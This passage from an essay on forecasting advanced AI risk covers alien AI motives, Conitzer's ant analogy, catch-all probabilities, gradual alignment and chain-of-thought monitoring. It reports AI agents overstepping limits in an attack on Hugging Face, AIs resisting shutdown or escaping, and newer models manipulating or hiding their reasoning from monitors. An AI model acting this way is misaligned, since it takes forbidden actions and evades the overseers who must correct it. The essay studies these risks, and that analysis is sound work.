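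### Alien motives without disaster

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, thinks the motives of AIs built with current techniques may well remain strange, but he denies that this makes disaster inevitable. If an AI pursues a long-term outcome as hard as it can, even a small flaw in its goal may be fatal. An AI that follows instructions and refuses certain actions can have odder motives and still be safe. Similarly, a shopkeeper can rely on an accountant who doesn't share her dream of opening a second shop, as long as he won't forge receipts. It hardly matters whether he refuses out of honesty, fear or a dislike of untidy records.

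The accountant's motives do matter when he meets a case that his rule doesn't clearly cover. Carlsmith admits that strange motives make it harder to predict how an AI will apply a prohibition in a new situation. An AI told to make a lot of money without breaking the law also has a reason to look for harmful schemes that the law allows. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human machines with alien drives to turn down chances to gain power.

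In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that when the company's agents attacked the AI firm Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that were out of bounds. The agents had learned some prohibitions well enough to obey them in an unfamiliar situation, but their makers had not foreseen which ones. Pachocki infers from the alienness of AI that we can't assume a machine will follow human principles, or extend them to new cases as a person would. He concludes that companies should proceed with extreme caution, though not that disaster is certain.

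### Dismissing fears as anthropomorphism

Other people find alienness reassuring. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of domineering men onto intelligence. On this view, power appeals to us because of how our ancestors competed, and a machine with a different history needn't care about power.

This works well against some fears. If someone worries that an AI will resent its years of service and take revenge, we can ask why it would feel resentment, which plausibly evolved to help animals deal with others who mistreated them. The same question counts against the hope that an AI will be grateful to its makers. But it doesn't remove the fear that an AI will resist being switched off, because even the agent that wanted only digits of pi had a reason to do so.

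The charge of anthropomorphism is also weaker against forecasts about language models, because these models learn from human writing. They may well imitate ambition, as they apparently imitate villains after training on insecure code. Someone who thinks a system is too unlike us to want power cannot consistently also take comfort in its faults being merely human, and that would be only mildly comforting anyway, since humans have often seized power.

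### Conitzer's ants

Suppose the optimists are right and a superintelligence does what we ask. Conitzer's ants suggest that we might still be unable to forecast the results. In his chapter, humans serve ants by doing what the ants would want *by the ants' own concepts*. He doesn't ask how this could have come about, and simply assumes that any kind of alignment he describes is feasible. Seven short memoirs by these humans show what follows from different arrangements:

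| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, and colonies collapse when one strikes |
| 2 | Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They set up anteater farms |
| 3 | Study anything, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and let it spread |
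| 4 | Give ants information, but not intervene | They can't explain the fungus to the ants |
| 5 | Act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use a fungicide |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the ant hill and other sacred things unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories that protect the ants, who stay on Earth |
| 7 | Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council argues about what that is, and engineers send some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

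As long as the ants' concepts limit what the humans may do, the humans can't do much about the fungus. Rewarding the humans for results leads to the farms. Protecting a list of sacred things is safer, but it rules out living on other planets in slightly different ant hills, which the ants might have liked.

The council in the last memoir tries to do better by working out what better-informed ants would want. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would have to be a very different creature. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them. He therefore thinks a lot depends on whether there are facts about right and wrong, as moral realists believe. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, though we might not like what it found. He imagines it might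 find that the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards.

Conitzer admits that the analogy is imperfect. Ants could never have made humans serve them, and humans and ants both evolved, whereas people would build the AI. Humans also have experiences, while an AI might have none and so find it harder to work out what we want. More importantly, he suspects that many alignment researchers don't have in mind a machine that is to us as we are to ants. They may be thinking of one that is far ahead of us in only a few abilities, or one that imitates people well without deep understanding. Such machines could still be very dangerous, but we could understand much of what they offered to do. He is less convinced that a machine ahead of us in everything would be only slightly ahead, which would let people follow its plans with enough help. He points out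 that people still struggle to understand quantum physics intuitively after a century.

We could also give an instruction that no ant could give, such as "explain each plan to us first, and drop it if we don't understand the explanation". This might rule out anteater farms, provided the explanations were honest. But if most of the best plans were beyond our concepts, the AI would have to drop them, and we would be in much the same position as the ants in the fifth memoir. That wouldn't be a catastrophe, and Conitzer allows that we might settle for missing some of what the universe has to offer. So the forecast that a superintelligence will obey us is vague even if it is correct, because obedience could lead to very different worlds.

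### The catch-all hypothesis

Forecasters cannot list every possible outcome of advanced AI, just as no ant could have listed anteater farms. One way to allow for this is to include a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of". It needs some of the probability even though nobody can say what it contains.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason to take this share seriously. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly chosen the best theory they could think of, only for a later generation to think of a better one that fitted the earlier evidence just as well. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Charles Darwin, for example, proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin didn't seriously consider that parents and children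 might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Forecasters of advanced AI have no system to examine, so they are probably at least as likely to miss something as scientists explaining existing evidence.

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that an advanced AI will resist being switched off. She considers every model of such a system that she can think of, and on average they give a probability of 60%. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that none of her models is right. If *q* is the unknown probability of resistance in that case, her forecast is:

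0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3*q* = 0.42 + 0.3*q*

Since *q* is between 0 and 1, the forecast lies between 42% and 72%. The width of this range always equals the share she gives the catch-all, here 30 percentage points. Someone who refuses all forecasts is in effect giving the catch-all 100%, so the range is 0 to 100%.

The same calculation shows what very confident forecasters have to believe. A pessimist who gives the catch-all 30% and puts the chance of disaster at 95% must believe that disaster is at least 83% likely in the cases he hasn't thought of, even if it is certain under all his known models. An optimist who gives the catch-all the same 30% and puts the chance of disaster at 1% must believe that the unknown cases are at least 96% safe, even if the known ones are perfectly safe. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept the pessimist's requirement, since they think that almost any strange mind with enough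 power would leave no room for us. But they then have to defend that claim for minds nobody has imagined, which is difficult for the same reasons that counting possible minds is difficult.

No formula gives the right size for the catch-all, but a forecaster could start with how often events have surprised her. If three of her last ten predictions about newly trained models failed in ways that none of her theories allowed for, 30% would be a reasonable start. The experts who failed to foresee emergent misalignment had reason to make theirs larger. But today's models may be a poor guide to how often a superintelligence would surprise us. If so, the catch-all should be larger still.

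### What a system can do and what it will want

The catch-all should usually be smaller for forecasts of AI systems' abilities than for forecasts of their goals, because abilities are easier to measure. METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A forecaster can plot this figure for successive models and extend the line.

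Even this is harder than it sounds. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only about every 196 days since 2019. If a model can do five-hour tasks today, the faster rate predicts 86-hour tasks in a year and the slower one 18-hour tasks. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, so its tests couldn't have reliably confirmed either prediction. Pachocki adds that current methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure, and that it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable machines are as they surpass people in more respects.

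Forecasters don't even have a trend to extrapolate when they try to predict what a system will want. Researchers can count how often a model lies in a set of tests, but they need a theory to predict whether it will lie in a situation unlike any of them. Pachocki says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Even a perfect forecast of ability would therefore not settle the most disputed question, which is whether a system will choose to do harm or good. If you learned that a system in 2028 could run a company for a year, you would know only how much of either it could do.

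### Small steps

Perhaps we never need to forecast a superintelligence from where we are now. If each new system is only slightly ahead of the last, people can study one before they build the next. The philosopher William MacAskill made this argument in his review of the book, suggesting that people could first align an AI slightly below human level, then use it to help align one at human level, then use both to help align the next, and so on. Barnett and colleagues agree that there are many levels of power between a powerless machine and an all-powerful one. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world.

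Bensinger answers with a story about a ruler who gives his general only one new soldier a day and so thinks the general can never stage a coup. The army will eventually be large enough, and tests of the general while he couldn't succeed may not show what he will do once he can. The story is a good objection to the view that gradual progress is enough by itself, but it assumes that the general is patient. A general who would take a small chance of ruling the country might try too early and give himself away, just as the pi agent would attempt to escape if its chance of success were 1%. Small steps would therefore be more likely to expose reckless systems than patient ones.

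Small errors can also add up. If each new system has a 99% chance of being as well aligned as the one before, and nobody corrects the failures, the chance that the whole series stays aligned is about 82% after 20 steps and 37% after 100. People can improve these odds by finding and fixing mistakes, but that takes time. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates, and he gives a 10–20% chance to much larger accelerations. Systems that used to arrive every six months would arrive every five to nine weeks. A team that needs four months to study each one could keep up before the change but would quickly fall behind afterward. MacAskill wants to slow this period down.

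Progress may not come in small steps. Bensinger says that in 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who did much to popularise the idea of gradual progress, gave a sudden takeoff a 30% probability. In 2022, Christiano said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about progress in AI mathematics, which he then lost. Behaviour can also change abruptly without a jump in ability, as GPT-4o's did after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

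Another difficulty, which Conitzer's ants help to show, is that each system may be close to the one before it but further from us. If a mouse could explain itself to an ant, a monkey to a mouse and a human to a monkey, the ant would still learn about fungicide only if the mouse could put it in terms an ant can grasp. Conitzer expects that an AI able to build a superintelligence would know about as little as we do about how things look to one, though he thinks it could give us some help.

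AI systems can already do a lot of research, but people still have to step in often. In September, OpenAI said that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. These figures come from OpenAI itself and cover AI research in general. Alignment research may be harder to hand over, because checking whether a model has become more honest is harder than checking whether it has become faster.

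Pachocki also reports progress on alignment, saying that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he says OpenAI's main way of checking such claims is becoming less reliable. The company reads the reasoning its models write out before they act, and avoids rewarding or punishing that reasoning so that the models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Pachocki has ideas for repairing the method, including monitors that read a model's internal activity directly.

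Bensinger complains that people can always hope for AI to transform alignment research next year, and asks what result would convince them that the plan isn't working. A reasonable answer would be that researchers are steadily losing the ability to check what new systems are thinking. Pachocki still hopes to automate alignment research, but he doesn't believe any company has made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to responsibly keep scaling up its systems at full speed for much longer.
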